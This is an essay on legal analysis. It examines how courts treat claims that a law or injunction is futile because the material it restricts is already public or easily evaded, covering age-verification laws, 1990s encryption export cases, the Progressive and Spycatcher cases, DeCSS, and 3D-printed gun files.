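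Neither opinion discussed VPNs or foreign websites, although Kagan mentioned that one major operator had already left the Texas market because of the cost. Where its visitors went is an obvious question, and under the majority's test Texas did not have to answer it. Thomas wrote that the law served the state's interest by preventing minors from "easily circumventing" the older ban on supplying them. On that reasoning the state needs to close the easy routes, and a teenager who uses a VPN has taken a slightly harder one. (Utah's rule on disguised locations is an attempt to close that route too.)

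### Evasion can help the state under strict scrutiny

Kagan would have asked whether any alternative protected children equally well while burdening adults less, but she did not assume that Texas would lose. Texas "may be right", she wrote, that filters cannot approach the effectiveness of age checks. Courts should not expect a law that effectively protects children to leave adults unaffected.

That seems a fair reading of how the facts may have changed. Reed's 95% figure comes from a time when most children went online at a family computer. He found in 2007 that American mobile carriers offered just crude filters on their phones, such as ones that let a child visit only approved sites. By 2024, according to a survey Thomas cited, 95% of American teenagers had access to a smartphone. If today's filters let more through than today's age checks do, that would weigh against the filters under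 strict scrutiny, and Texas might have won under the dissent's test as well. Under the test the majority chose, the Court did not have to decide whether filters or age checks work better.

### Does the Texas ruling extend to social media?

The majority's reasoning depends on an unusual kind of material, which the Constitution protects for adults but not for children. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), an article in the *Cato Supreme Court Review* by one of the challengers' lawyers, argues that the holdings therefore reach only laws about material "harmful to minors". The losing side could be expected to argue this, but the opinion supports it. Thomas said repeatedly that a state may demand proof of age because children have no right to see the material.

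Most of what teenagers see on social media is lawful for them. A 2023 Ohio law requires many platforms to get a parent's consent before anyone under 16 can open an account. NetChoice, a tech trade association, sued, and a federal trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, ruled for Ohio.

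A child can get round a consent rule by giving a false date of birth or clicking the consent button meant for a parent. How much that matters in the next case depends on how the judge classifies the law. If the judge treats it as a restriction on what children may read and say, the state has to show that less restrictive tools, such as the parental controls already on most phones, would work less well, and a high rate of false birthdates would weaken its case. If the judge treats it as a rule about opening accounts, regardless of their content, the judge is likely to ask only whether the rule helps. Courts outside the Sixth Circuit are free to disagree with it.

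### Australia's minimum age of 16

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required platforms such as Instagram and TikTok to take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from having accounts. Companies that fail to do so risk a penalty of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. By requiring only reasonable steps, Parliament allowed for some evasion. If a 14-year-old gets past a careful platform's checks, that does not show that the platform broke the law, much less that the law is invalid.

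In January 2026 Australia's eSafety Commissioner reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts belonging to under-16s. This suggests that companies did act, which partly answers the claim that they would ignore the law. But the figure is a poor measure of evasion because it counts accounts, not children. One teenager may have had several accounts, some of them long unused, and may have soon opened another by using an older relative's face to pass the age check. To measure evasion, the regulator would have to ask a representative sample of children what they still use and compare the answers with a survey from before the law began.

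Two challenges reached the High Court, Australia's highest court, in late 2025. The Digital Freedom Project, a campaign group, brought one with two 15-year-olds, and the discussion site Reddit brought the other. Australia has no equivalent of the First Amendment, so the challengers rely on a freedom of political communication that the High Court has found implied in the constitution. The court applies a form of proportionality review to laws that burden that freedom.

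The evasion argument is weaker here than it was against COPA and stronger than it was in Texas. To be suitable, a law need only be rationally connected to its purpose, and a ban that many teenagers evade still meets that test. At the necessity stage, an alternative counts only if it is obvious and compelling, equally practicable and significantly less burdensome, so the challengers cannot simply point to parental controls and leave the government to show that they are inadequate. The number of teenagers who still have accounts would matter most in the final balancing, where the court weighs what the law achieves against the burden on young people who want to talk about politics.

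Reddit makes an argument that does not depend on how many minors get round the law. The law stops a 15-year-old from having an account, but not from reading public pages without one. Reddit says children are easier to protect when logged in, because account settings can limit what they see. The government can reply that accounts also let platforms send notifications and build personal feeds, and that these features were much of the reason for the law. If the judges accept that, leaving public pages open is consistent with the law's purpose.

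## Did it matter that strong encryption was already available abroad?

In the 1990s the United States tried to keep strong encryption software from leaving the country, although people abroad could already download much of it from foreign servers. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Critics said the export rules were futile because the code was public, and that they only moved sales to foreign companies. Three men sued the government over the rules. Some judges refused to consider foreign availability, and those who ruled against the government did so for other reasons.

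The government worried about losing access to foreign communications, which the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts. The agency's deputy director told a court that the spread of encryption would help foreign targets hide information from the NSA.

### What the rules controlled

Until late 1996, civilian encryption software was on the United States Munitions List, along with tanks and military radar. Under the Arms Export Control Act, anyone sending it abroad needed a State Department licence.

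On 15 November 1996 President Bill Clinton ordered the transfer of responsibility for non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The department's rules, issued on 30 December, made exporting easier for some companies. After a single review, a company could export mass-market software with short keys, or software with a "key recovery" feature that let an authorised third party unlock messages. It could also export some products with 56-bit keys if it promised to develop products with key recovery.

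Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the number of possible keys. A computer that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key, and far longer than the age of the universe to try every 128-bit key. The 40-bit products that companies could export most easily were therefore also the easiest for the NSA to read.

The move changed almost nothing for people who wanted to publish encryption code, and the government conceded that the essential requirements had not changed. They needed a licence to export code to any country except Canada. Posting code on the internet counted as an export unless the person took precautions against foreign downloads, and one judge found such precautions nearly impossible for most people.

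Commerce Department rules normally exempt publicly available software from export controls, but President Clinton withheld that exemption from encryption. He declared that exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" from foreign sources. The executive branch had therefore considered and rejected the argument that foreign availability made controls futile before anyone could raise it against the new rules.

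### The book and the disk

In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier. The book includes source code, the human-readable form of a program, for a number of encryption methods. The department answered in less than three weeks that it did not control the book. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code. The department replied that the disk was a "defense article" and needed a licence, and it rejected his two appeals.

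Officials treated the printed code as information and the code on the disk as software. The code on the disk was not quite ready to use, because a user still had to add some instructions and run it through an ordinary compiler to turn it into something a computer could execute. But someone with only the book had to type or scan the code first. The Commerce Department wrote the same distinction into its 1996 rules, although it reserved the right to control printed code that was easy to scan.

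In 1997 supporters of PGP, a program for encrypting email, tested the distinction by sending its source code out of the United States as a set of printed books. Volunteers in Europe scanned and corrected more than 6,000 pages to produce a working version. Only one group had to do this work, because everyone else abroad could then download the result.

### Karn and the statute that kept judges out

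Karn sued in September 1995. He first argued that it was arbitrary to treat the disk differently from the book. Arbitrariness is a standard ground for challenging a federal agency, and the enforceability objection would have fit it well.

In 1989, Congress provided that the designation of items as defence articles "shall not be subject to judicial review". Karn argued that this barred review only of how the list of defence articles was written, so a judge could still decide whether his disk was on it. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called that reading "strained and unreasonable". He thought every exporter who learned its product was on the list would otherwise sue. He also noted that Congress had barred judges from reviewing similar decisions by the Commerce Department (as it largely still does under the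 2018 statute that now governs them).

The bar did not cover constitutional claims. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999), a commentary on the litigation, described such a claim as about the only way for an exporter to get into court. This is why disputes over whether the controls made sense became disputes over whether computer code is speech.

Richey assumed that Karn's code was speech, at least together with the comments that explained it to human readers. He found that the government was regulating the disk for what it could do, not for any idea it expressed, so he applied the intermediate test from *O'Brien*, the draft-card case. Karn argued that the disk posed no danger because the same code was already available abroad, on the internet and elsewhere, or was weak enough for the NSA to break.

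Richey accused Karn of trying to disguise a disagreement with the President's foreign policy as a dispute about facts. The President had decided that the spread of encryption would harm the country, even though some of it was already on the internet. Richey wrote that even if this was a factual question, it was not one "into which this Court can or will delve". He quoted the Supreme Court's 1948 statement that foreign policy involves "large elements of prophecy" and belongs to the elected branches.

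His one answer on the substance was that without the controls, foreign intelligence sources would have more encryption products to use. That is surely true, but it does not answer Karn, because a foreign spy needs only one good program. If good programs are already on foreign servers, adding another does not make the spy's messages harder to read.

Karn also lost his challenge to the different treatment of the book and the disk. He had repeated his claim of arbitrariness under the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, but that required the government to show only a reasonable fit between its purpose and its method. Karn had conceded that the code took more time and effort to use from the book than from the disk, and Richey found that enough to make the distinction rational.

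Karn appealed. While the appeal was pending, Clinton moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department, and in 1997 the appeals court sent the case back to the trial court.

### Bernstein wins on procedure

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle while he was a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. Officials told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for the source code, an academic paper about the method and instructions in English.

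Bernstein argued that this was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. American judges presume such rules are invalid. Since a 1965 case about film censorship, they have asked whether a licensing system has three safeguards: a short, fixed deadline for the official's decision, quick access to court for the applicant, and a rule that the censor must justify any refusal there.

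In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the State Department's system lacked these safeguards. Eight months later, in a 1997 decision in the same case, she ruled against the Commerce Department's version. Commerce had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. Officials could refuse a licence just by saying that the export was contrary to national security or foreign policy, and the applicant could not challenge the refusal in court. This lack of judicial review helped Bernstein win, although a bar on review had defeated Karn's first claim.

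Patel also considered whether the controls could work, given that they exempted printed code. At the hearing the government's lawyers admitted that people could turn printed code into a working product, but said that it took a good deal of skill. Patel was "somewhat confounded" by this defence, and asked in effect why, if encryption was such a serious threat, the government would leave it freely available to the foreigners who were best at using computers. The lawyers conceded that the distinction between printed and other code made things harder only for "the more inept". Patel replied that people who posed a greater threat would probably be more willing to spend the time, so the exemption undermined the purpose of the rules.

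Patel came closer than any other judge in these cases to accepting the enforceability objection, but her ruling did not depend on it. She used the objection to show that the exemption for print was irrational and might lead scholars to censor themselves. The lack of safeguards would have been just as serious if the controls had stopped every copy. She quoted Clinton's finding about foreign availability without deciding whether it was right.

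Her order also protected only Bernstein and anyone who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program, and the courts suspended it while the government appealed.

Judge Betty Fletcher's reasoning in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* did not depend on whether foreigners could get the same software elsewhere. Her Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein two to one in May 1999. She wrote that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas much as economists use graphs, so requiring them to get permission, with no real standards or safeguards, was an unlawful prior restraint. She stressed that the holding was narrow. The panel did not say that all software is speech, or decide what test the controls would face if the government repaired the licensing procedure.

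Judge T.G. Nelson, dissenting, thought that source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine. He cited the exemption for print as evidence that the government was not trying to suppress ideas. Patel had called this gap in the rule irrational, but Nelson saw it as a sign of restraint. A Quebec judge had drawn a similar conclusion from the foreign magazines that Canada's tobacco law let in. Patel and Nelson could both be right, because an exemption for books may protect scientific debate and also give a capable adversary an easy way around the rule.

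On 30 September 1999, less than five months after the panel ruled, a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to have a larger group of judges rehear the case, and they withdrew the opinion. The rehearing never took place, so Bernstein's victory on appeal never became settled law, although other courts have often cited it.

### Junger loses, then half wins

Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, taught a course on computers and the law. He wanted to put some encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs were subject to the export controls, but it let him export the first chapter of his textbook, which had encryption code printed in it. He sued without applying for a licence.

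In *Junger v. Daley* (1998), Judge James Gwin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio ruled against Junger. He reasoned that the First Amendment protects code only insofar as it expresses ideas, and that people export encryption code almost entirely for what it does. He rejected the prior-restraint argument for the same reason, so he never considered the safeguards that had decided Bernstein's case. He then applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the export rules.

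Unlike Richey, Gwin addressed foreign availability directly. He held that the government's interest was "not diminished" even if some encryption software was already available abroad, because the government could still want to limit future distribution. It could also want to keep the most effective programs, such as those with 128-bit keys, from spreading widely.

This is a better argument than Richey's count of products, since software goes out of date and a control that fails to contain this year's programs may still delay next year's. But it depends on foreign programmers being behind. If they could already write software with 128-bit keys, holding back American versions would cause very little delay. Gwin did not examine whether they could, and the test he used did not require him to. He only had to find that the government would achieve its aim less effectively without the rules, and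 he thought it "surely" would.

He also defended the line between print and disk. He reasoned that a picture has the same effect on a screen as in a magazine, but code on a disk can direct a computer, while code on paper only describes instructions. Someone with an electronic copy could turn it into a working program "with a single keystroke". That difference exists at first, but people who scanned the printed PGP books also ended up with an electronic copy.

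In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed Gwin in *Junger v. Daley*. Chief Judge Boyce Martin held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. He agreed with Gwin that intermediate scrutiny applied but read it more strictly. Following a 1994 Supreme Court case about cable television, he required the government to show that the harms were real and that its rules would in fact reduce them directly and materially.

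On that reading, evidence that anyone abroad could already get the same software would have mattered a great deal, but the judges did not weigh any. The government had relaxed its rules three months earlier, so the judges sent the case back for Gwin to consider whether Junger could still challenge the new rules.

### How much encryption was there abroad?

Richey refused to weigh substantial evidence. The Defense Department had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study encryption policy. In its 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, the council recommended that the government gradually relax the export controls but not eliminate them. It thought products using the Data Encryption Standard, a common method with a 56-bit key, should be easy to export. Judges in both *Bernstein* courts cited the study's finding that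 companies were afraid to criticise the officials who decided on their licences, but neither ruling depended on its advice about the controls.

In June 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University reported finding 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 used strong methods such as Triple DES, which applies the Data Encryption Standard three times. Foreign governments and criminal groups could evidently buy strong encryption without dealing with an American company.

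The survey is good evidence for the futility argument as Karn made it, but it counted products rather than users. In the 1990s most computer users relied on whatever encryption came with their browser or email program, and American companies made the most popular of these programs. Because of the controls, the versions they sold abroad often had 40-bit keys.

Suppose the NSA wants to read the messages of 100 foreign targets. Twenty install a strong encryption program from Germany or Israel, and the other 80 use the American software on their computers without thinking about its keys. The controls do nothing about the 20, but they keep the messages of the other 80 readable. They would still be very useful to the NSA, even if a survey accurately listed hundreds of foreign products.

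Patel would reply that the dangerous people are among the 20. That is a strong reply, because the government had justified the controls by pointing to terrorists and foreign militaries. To settle the matter, a judge would need to know what the government's actual targets used. Only the NSA could have known that, and it would probably not have published the answer. This secrecy is a better reason for deference than the one Richey gave. It also means that a challenger in a case like this can seldom prove that the controls are futile, however many foreign products there are.

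The controls also gave foreign companies an advantage over American ones and left ordinary people abroad with weak protection against criminals as well as the NSA. Richey refused to balance the harm to speech against the harm to security, because he would have had to examine how much the exports threatened security.

### Who relaxed the rules?

The Clinton administration announced in September 1999 that it would loosen the controls, and the Commerce Department published the new rules in January 2000. Companies could export products with keys of any length to most foreign customers after one technical review. People could post publicly available source code online if they told the government where it was. Some controls remained, including bans on exports to a few countries such as Iran and North Korea.

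No court had forced the administration to do this. When the new rules came out, Karn and Junger had lost in the trial courts. Bernstein had won, but the order protecting him was on hold and the appeals court had withdrawn its opinion. Junger won his appeal in April 2000, after the change. That month the Ninth Circuit dismissed the government's appeal in Bernstein's case and sent the case back to the trial court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein then amended his complaint to argue that the new rules were still too burdensome, and the litigation continued into 2003.

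The EFF, which represented Bernstein, has a more flattering view of the case. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, quotes its description of *Bernstein* as a landmark that established code as speech and changed the export regulations. Rozenshtein, a law professor who thinks the case gives little protection to AI models, points out that the opinion has no legal force. (He says that the State Department settled with Bernstein, but the Clearinghouse's account of a dismissal and an amended complaint is more detailed.)

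The EFF still has a reasonable claim to some of the credit for the change in policy. The panel ruled in May 1999, and the administration announced the change in September, while its request for a rehearing was pending. After the court agreed to rehear the case, the government asked in October to postpone the argument. It may have wanted to avoid a defeat that would bind every federal court in the western states. The new rules are also evidence that the lawsuits had some influence. Software companies mainly wanted to sell finished products, but Bernstein and Junger wanted to post source code that anyone could read, and the rules specifically provided for that.

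But the administration had other reasons to relax the controls. Software companies had complained for years about losing sales to foreign competitors, and a House bill to loosen the controls had more than 250 co-sponsors, a majority of the chamber. These pressures explain the change for commercial products better than the lawsuits do, since no court had ruled for a company that wanted to sell them. Foreign availability had not helped Karn in court, but it was important to the companies' argument for relaxing the controls. Most likely, business and Congress got the controls relaxed, while the litigation affected the timing and helped to loosen the controls on source code.

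The courts did not change the encryption rules, some of which remained in force, and the opinion in Bernstein's favour was not based on unenforceability. If that opinion had stood, the government could have answered it by adding deadlines, clear standards and a right to go to court. It could then have kept refusing licences for code that foreigners already had, at least until a judge decided how strict a test the controls themselves should face, a question Fletcher had left open.

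## What do courts do when the forbidden material is already public?

Philip Karn challenged a standing export rule by arguing that copies of his encryption code were already available abroad, but the judge refused to weigh that fact. Courts give public availability much more weight when a government or company seeks an injunction against one publisher. Such an order usually covers a particular book or file, and it may protect nothing if that material is already widely available.

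A publisher who wins because the material is already public may win less than it seems, because the law stays in force. In 1988 the British government lost a court case to stop newspapers from printing a spy's memoirs. According to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament's debates, the Attorney-General said the judges had refused the order solely because of wide publication abroad. They had also held that members of the security services owe the state a lifelong duty of silence, so another spy who wrote a book could expect an injunction.

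### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the US Department of Energy an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked officials to check its accuracy. The officials asked the magazine to cut the technical parts. It refused, and the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids anyone to disclose weapons data if they have reason to believe it will harm the United States or help a foreign nation.

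In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the magazine argued that the information in Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb was available to "any diligent seeker". Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin disagreed and granted a preliminary injunction in March. He found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources. Even where the facts were public, he thought, Morland had needed skill to pick out the relevant ones and combine them.

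Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work. He recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked a simple point about chain reactions, and nobody noticed for about a year. He accepted that other countries might well get the bomb eventually, but said that "time itself may be very important".

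That is a good answer to a claim of futility, because an order that only delays a danger may still be worth making. But Warren had little evidence of how long the delay would be. He noted that only five countries had the bomb 26 years after the first American test, and took this as a sign that the information was hard to get. It could equally mean that the industry was hard to build, as he had just said.

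In June the magazine asked the judge to lift the order because "the secret is out". It pointed to two government reports that officials had declassified by mistake and that had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. At least one of them set out all three key concepts. It also cited newspaper and magazine articles about bomb design, some of them prompted by the case.

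The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin kept the injunction. Warren held that a mistaken release did not put the reports into the public domain "from a legal point of view". He admitted that it was a matter of conjecture whether foreign scientists or agents had read them. This reasoning is weak, because copied reports would be just as useful to a foreign weapons designer whether or not officials had released them on purpose. Warren was more persuasive about the press articles, which he found speculative and vague. One of them mentioned soft X-rays reflected off the bomb's casing, but only as something the inventors "may have come up with". Morland's article would have let readers tell which of these scattered guesses were right.

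On 16 September another Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur student of bomb design, that described much the same ideas. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. The government, not a court, decided that the order had become useless, and by dropping the case it avoided an appeal ruling on whether the order had been lawful.

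### *Spycatcher*

Peter Wright, a retired officer of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, wrote his memoirs, *Spycatcher*, in Australia. In July 1986 English judges temporarily barred the *Observer* and the *Guardian* from printing his allegations. A year later the *Sunday Times* published an extract two days before the book went on sale in the United States, and copies soon reached Britain.

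A majority of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, still kept the temporary orders in place on 30 July 1987. Lord Templeman later summed up the principle as preventing "mass circulation in this country" of harmful confidential information, in a judgment reprinted in *A Selection of Sample Judgments*. On that view, an order can be useful even if some readers already have the book.

Fifteen months later the House of Lords refused to make the orders permanent. In *Attorney General v Observer Ltd and ors* (1990), decided in October 1988 and reported two years later, Lord Keith said he refused the order simply because "all possible damage to the interest of the Crown has already been done", and that he was not balancing press freedom against security. Lord Griffiths thought the law "would indeed be an ass" if it forbade newspapers to discuss a book anyone in Britain could obtain.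 Lord Goff could not see why people who had obtained a copy should be able to read the book while others could not buy it in their local bookshop.

The government had conceded that hostile intelligence services could learn nothing more from publication in Britain, so it relied on other harms. Sir Robert Armstrong, the Cabinet Secretary, testified that publication would hurt morale in MI5, frighten informers, worry allied services and tempt other officers to write books. The trial judge had examined each harm and found, in nearly every case, that the damage had already happened or that an injunction would not repair it. He gave some weight to the risk that reporters would press other officers for their side of the story.

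Griffiths broadly agreed but did not reject the argument about morale in principle. He would have granted the injunction, even though the book was public, if he had thought that further publication would stop MI5 from operating efficiently. So even after a secret is published, the government can win if it proves that an order would prevent some other harm, which it failed to do here.

The judges disagreed about whether the *Sunday Times* should be allowed to print more extracts. The paper had agreed to pay £150,000 for the serial rights while the book was still under embargo in Australia. Lord Griffiths would have stopped it, although the paper's lawyers called a ban "a futile exercise". He wanted to make it unprofitable for newspapers to encourage publication abroad, and he pointed out that the public would lose nothing, since other papers could print the same material. The majority agreed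 with Lord Brightman, who did not see how banning one newspaper would help the public if every other newspaper was free to print the book.

In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights held that the temporary orders had been justified until 30 July 1987 but not afterwards. By then the book was on sale in the United States, and the government's remaining case was mostly about discouraging other officers and protecting the service's reputation. The court did not consider that enough to keep newspapers silent. According to Hansard (1991), ministers nevertheless said the ruling confirmed the government's right to ask for an order before confidential material becomes public.

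One partly dissenting judge, whose opinion is on the legal research site Lexploria, called the result "somewhat inconsistent" because the two periods belonged to the same proceedings and the newspapers had faced essentially the same restrictions throughout. But the court also had to weigh what the restrictions could still protect, and that had changed when the book came out. Oddly, the American edition appeared sixteen days before the start of the period in which the court found a violation.

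### One program, two results

Film companies scrambled DVDs to stop people from copying them. In October 1999, Jon Johansen, a Norwegian, posted a program called DeCSS that undid the scrambling. In California and New York, the industry sued people who had reposted it and won court orders against them. Copies of DeCSS were already all over the internet, but the California courts eventually threw out their order and the New York courts kept theirs.

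The California plaintiff, the DVD Copy Control Association, licensed the scrambling system to manufacturers and claimed that DeCSS contained its trade secrets. It counted at least 118 web pages in 11 states and 11 countries that had posted the program or linked to it, and about 93 still did. Supporters of DeCSS handed out disks at the courthouse, and some people wore T-shirts with parts of the code printed on the back.

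The trial judge granted a preliminary injunction in January 2000 against Andrew Bunner and other website owners. According to the Supreme Court of California's *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), he held that "a possibility or even a likelihood that an order may be disobeyed" was no reason to refuse an injunction. He also feared that if posting a trade secret online ended its legal protection, thieves would have an incentive to post what they stole as quickly and widely as possible.

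The California Supreme Court held that the injunction did not violate free speech guarantees, but only on the assumption that the scrambling system was still a secret. It sent the question of secrecy back to the California Court of Appeal, which found in *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004) that the evidence did not support the injunction.

The appeal judges accepted that information posted online could remain secret if the posting was "sufficiently obscure or transient" that competitors never learned of it. But programmers had been discussing how to crack the system since July 1999, and one had remarked that coders who saw the method "don't have a 'forget' button for their brains". When DeCSS appeared, people around the world were waiting to copy it, and by early November online magazines were telling readers where to find it. The court concluded that "untold numbers"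 of people had downloaded it by the time of the lawsuit (quoted in Fineman, 2004, *Cases of Note*).

The spread of the secret weakened the association's case in two ways. If the secret was already public when Bunner posted the program, he had not disclosed a secret, and the association had no evidence of when he posted it. If it was public by January 2000, an order against disclosure could not prevent further harm, whatever he had done before. Because the order restrained speech, the judges also examined the evidence for themselves instead of deferring to the trial judge.

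Eight film studios brought the New York case, *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes*, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. That 1998 federal law forbids offering tools designed mainly to break copy protection, whether or not the tools are secret. The defendant Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, fought the case to the end. When a preliminary order made him take the program off the magazine's website, he linked to other sites that carried it, nearly 500 by July 2000.

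In August 2000, Judge Lewis Kaplan permanently barred Eric Corley from posting DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, or knowingly linking to it in order to spread it. Kaplan rejected the claim that the order was pointless, reasoning that someone about to burn a neighbour's pasture cannot excuse himself by pointing to a wildfire heading the same way. He added that a different rule would let defendants keep breaking the law because others were breaking it too, many of them at the defendants' urging.

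The federal appeals court in New York applied intermediate scrutiny and affirmed Judge Kaplan's ruling in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). The judges worried about what people would do with DeCSS, writing that someone with a digital film could make a "virtually perfect copy" and distribute it instantly "to countless recipients throughout the world". Each person who did not get DeCSS was therefore one fewer source of such copies.

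The New York result makes sense because the studios still had something to lose. Suppose that 10,000 people would use DeCSS if a search engine led them to it, but only 2,000 would if they had to ask for it in a programmers' forum. An order that left only the forum copies would reduce the number of users by 80%. The same order would not protect a trade secret, because a rival manufacturer needs only one engineer who reads the forum.

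But Kaplan did not show that his order had an effect of that size. His comparison works only if the defendant's fire would burn grass that the wildfire would miss. With hundreds of other copies online, most people who wanted DeCSS could probably find it without Corley's help. Kaplan's answer about incentives is better, since it would hold even if this order achieved little.

### A story everyone could look up

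In January 2016 the English Court of Appeal temporarily barred the *Sun on Sunday*, a tabloid, from reporting the extramarital sex life of a well-known entertainer with young children, known in the case as PJS. An American magazine named him in April, and publications in Canada and Scotland and many websites followed.

The newspaper's publisher then asked for the order to be lifted because it "served no useful purpose", according to the UKSC Blog's *Case Comment PJS v News Group Newspapers Limited*. The Court of Appeal agreed. In *PJS v News Group Newspapers Ltd* (2016), the UK Supreme Court reversed that decision by four to one and restored the order until trial.

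Lord Mance wrote the main judgment. The majority distinguished the material already online from the "media storm" that would follow if English newspapers could print the story (UKSC Blog). They thought PJS would probably win a permanent injunction at trial "notwithstanding the internet and social media publication" (court press summary, quoted by the legal blog ObiterJ, 2016). The court also took the view that damages awarded afterwards are not always an effective remedy for an invasion of privacy (IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law).

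Lord Neuberger, who agreed with Mance, said that PJS would have had serious difficulty getting a permanent injunction if he had relied only on secrecy. But the right to privacy also protects people from intrusion, and a family that has already suffered some intrusion can suffer more.

Lord Keith had anticipated this in the *Spycatcher* case. His example was the Duchess of Argyll, who in the 1960s stopped a newspaper from printing secrets of her marriage that her former husband had disclosed. Keith thought that even if an American paper had printed them first, she could still have objected to publication in England, where readers were more interested in her. The House of Lords refused to protect MI5's secrets, reasoning that a second publication would do no more harm than the first, but for a private person the second might do more.

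Lord Toulson dissented and would have let the newspaper publish. He thought the form of publication should make little difference once the information was widely available. He also worried that the public would lose respect for the law if judges seemed out of touch with what people already knew.

Toulson's concern is reasonable, particularly when a Scottish paper can print what an English one cannot. But a newspaper that says everyone already knows a story has to explain why it still wants to print it. The majority also saw no public interest in the story on the evidence before them. If the story had concerned a minister's misuse of public money, the same extra intrusion might not have justified the order.

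### Files for 3D-printed guns

In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, posted plans for a 3D-printable plastic pistol. Within days the State Department told the group to take them down under the same export law that had covered Karn's disk. By then people had downloaded the plans more than 100,000 times.

The group sued, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to lift the restriction while the case went on. The judges were concerned that anything the group posted in the meantime would stay on foreign sites permanently, even if the government later won, whereas waiting would only delay the group. The court therefore treated the permanence of online copies, which challengers usually cite to show that a ban is useless, as a reason to keep one in place.

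In 2018 the government settled with Defense Distributed and agreed to let it publish its gun files. Several states sued in Seattle to stop the change, fearing guns without serial numbers that metal detectors might miss. Defense Distributed answered that the files were already on the internet, but Judge Robert Lasnik issued a preliminary injunction in August. He reasoned that even if a skilled searcher might find a copy in some remote part of the internet, the group could still cause harm by offering the files on its own well-known site.

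Like the New York judges in the DVD case, Lasnik was concerned with how easily people could get the files, not with whether they were secret. The weakness of his order was that export law covered publishing the files on the open internet but not mailing them to Americans. Wilson announced the next day that he would sell them by mail. The order still kept the files from people abroad and from anyone who wanted a free and anonymous download. It did much less to stop Americans who were willing to pay, including those who could not legally buy a gun in a shop.

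Lasnik ruled for the states again in 2019 because the State Department had not properly explained its change of position. The government then moved control of most such files to the Commerce Department, which requires a licence to post gun files that are ready for a printer. Lasnik blocked that move too, but the Ninth Circuit lifted his order in 2021 because Congress had barred judges from reviewing such decisions. Karn had lost his first claim because of a similar bar. Neither side's argument about copies already online affected the Ninth Circuit's ruling.

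New Jersey went further in 2018 by making it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who are not licensed gun makers. Defense Distributed sued in Texas, and Fifth Circuit rulings in 2020 and 2022 were about whether a Texas court could hear the case. Under the milder tests for such a statute, New Jersey could answer a claim that the ban is futile by arguing that it makes the files somewhat harder to get.

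### Does the rule reward the leaker?

Judges who keep an order in place often say that lifting it would let a wrongdoer defeat the law by spreading the material widely enough. Griffiths said it would "make a mockery of the duty of confidence" if spies could end the duty by breaching it. The trial judge in Bunner's case and Kaplan in New York said much the same about computer code.

Goff gave the best reply. A zookeeper who releases rare birds can no longer have a duty to look after them, but is still liable for letting them go. Similarly, he argued, a spy who publishes a secret should owe the government compensation or his profits, even though the secret no longer exists. The House of Lords made the *Sunday Times* hand over its profits from the extract it had printed before the American edition came out. The paper had argued that American publication was imminent, but Keith said that this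 excuse "will not hold water for a moment", so a publisher can rely on a leak only after it has happened.

Goff's reply works only against people whom a court can reach and who have made money. Wright was in Australia with his royalties, as Goff admitted. Griffiths mentioned another former officer, Mr Cavendish, who had printed a memoir at his own expense and so had no profits to surrender. Most of the people who reposted DeCSS made no profit either, and nor would anyone who released the weights of an AI model for free. Few of them could pay damages that covered the harm, so the state would have to rely on criminal penalties or on getting an order before the material spread.

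## When does a law fail for demanding the impossible?

American judges have been more receptive to challengers who cannot do what a law requires, or who can do it only by burdening people the law was never meant to reach, than to those who argue that obeying would achieve nothing. Eric Corley and the *Observer* made the latter argument about court orders they were able to obey. Corley could have taken DeCSS off his magazine's website, and the *Observer* could have refrained from publishing Peter Wright's allegations.

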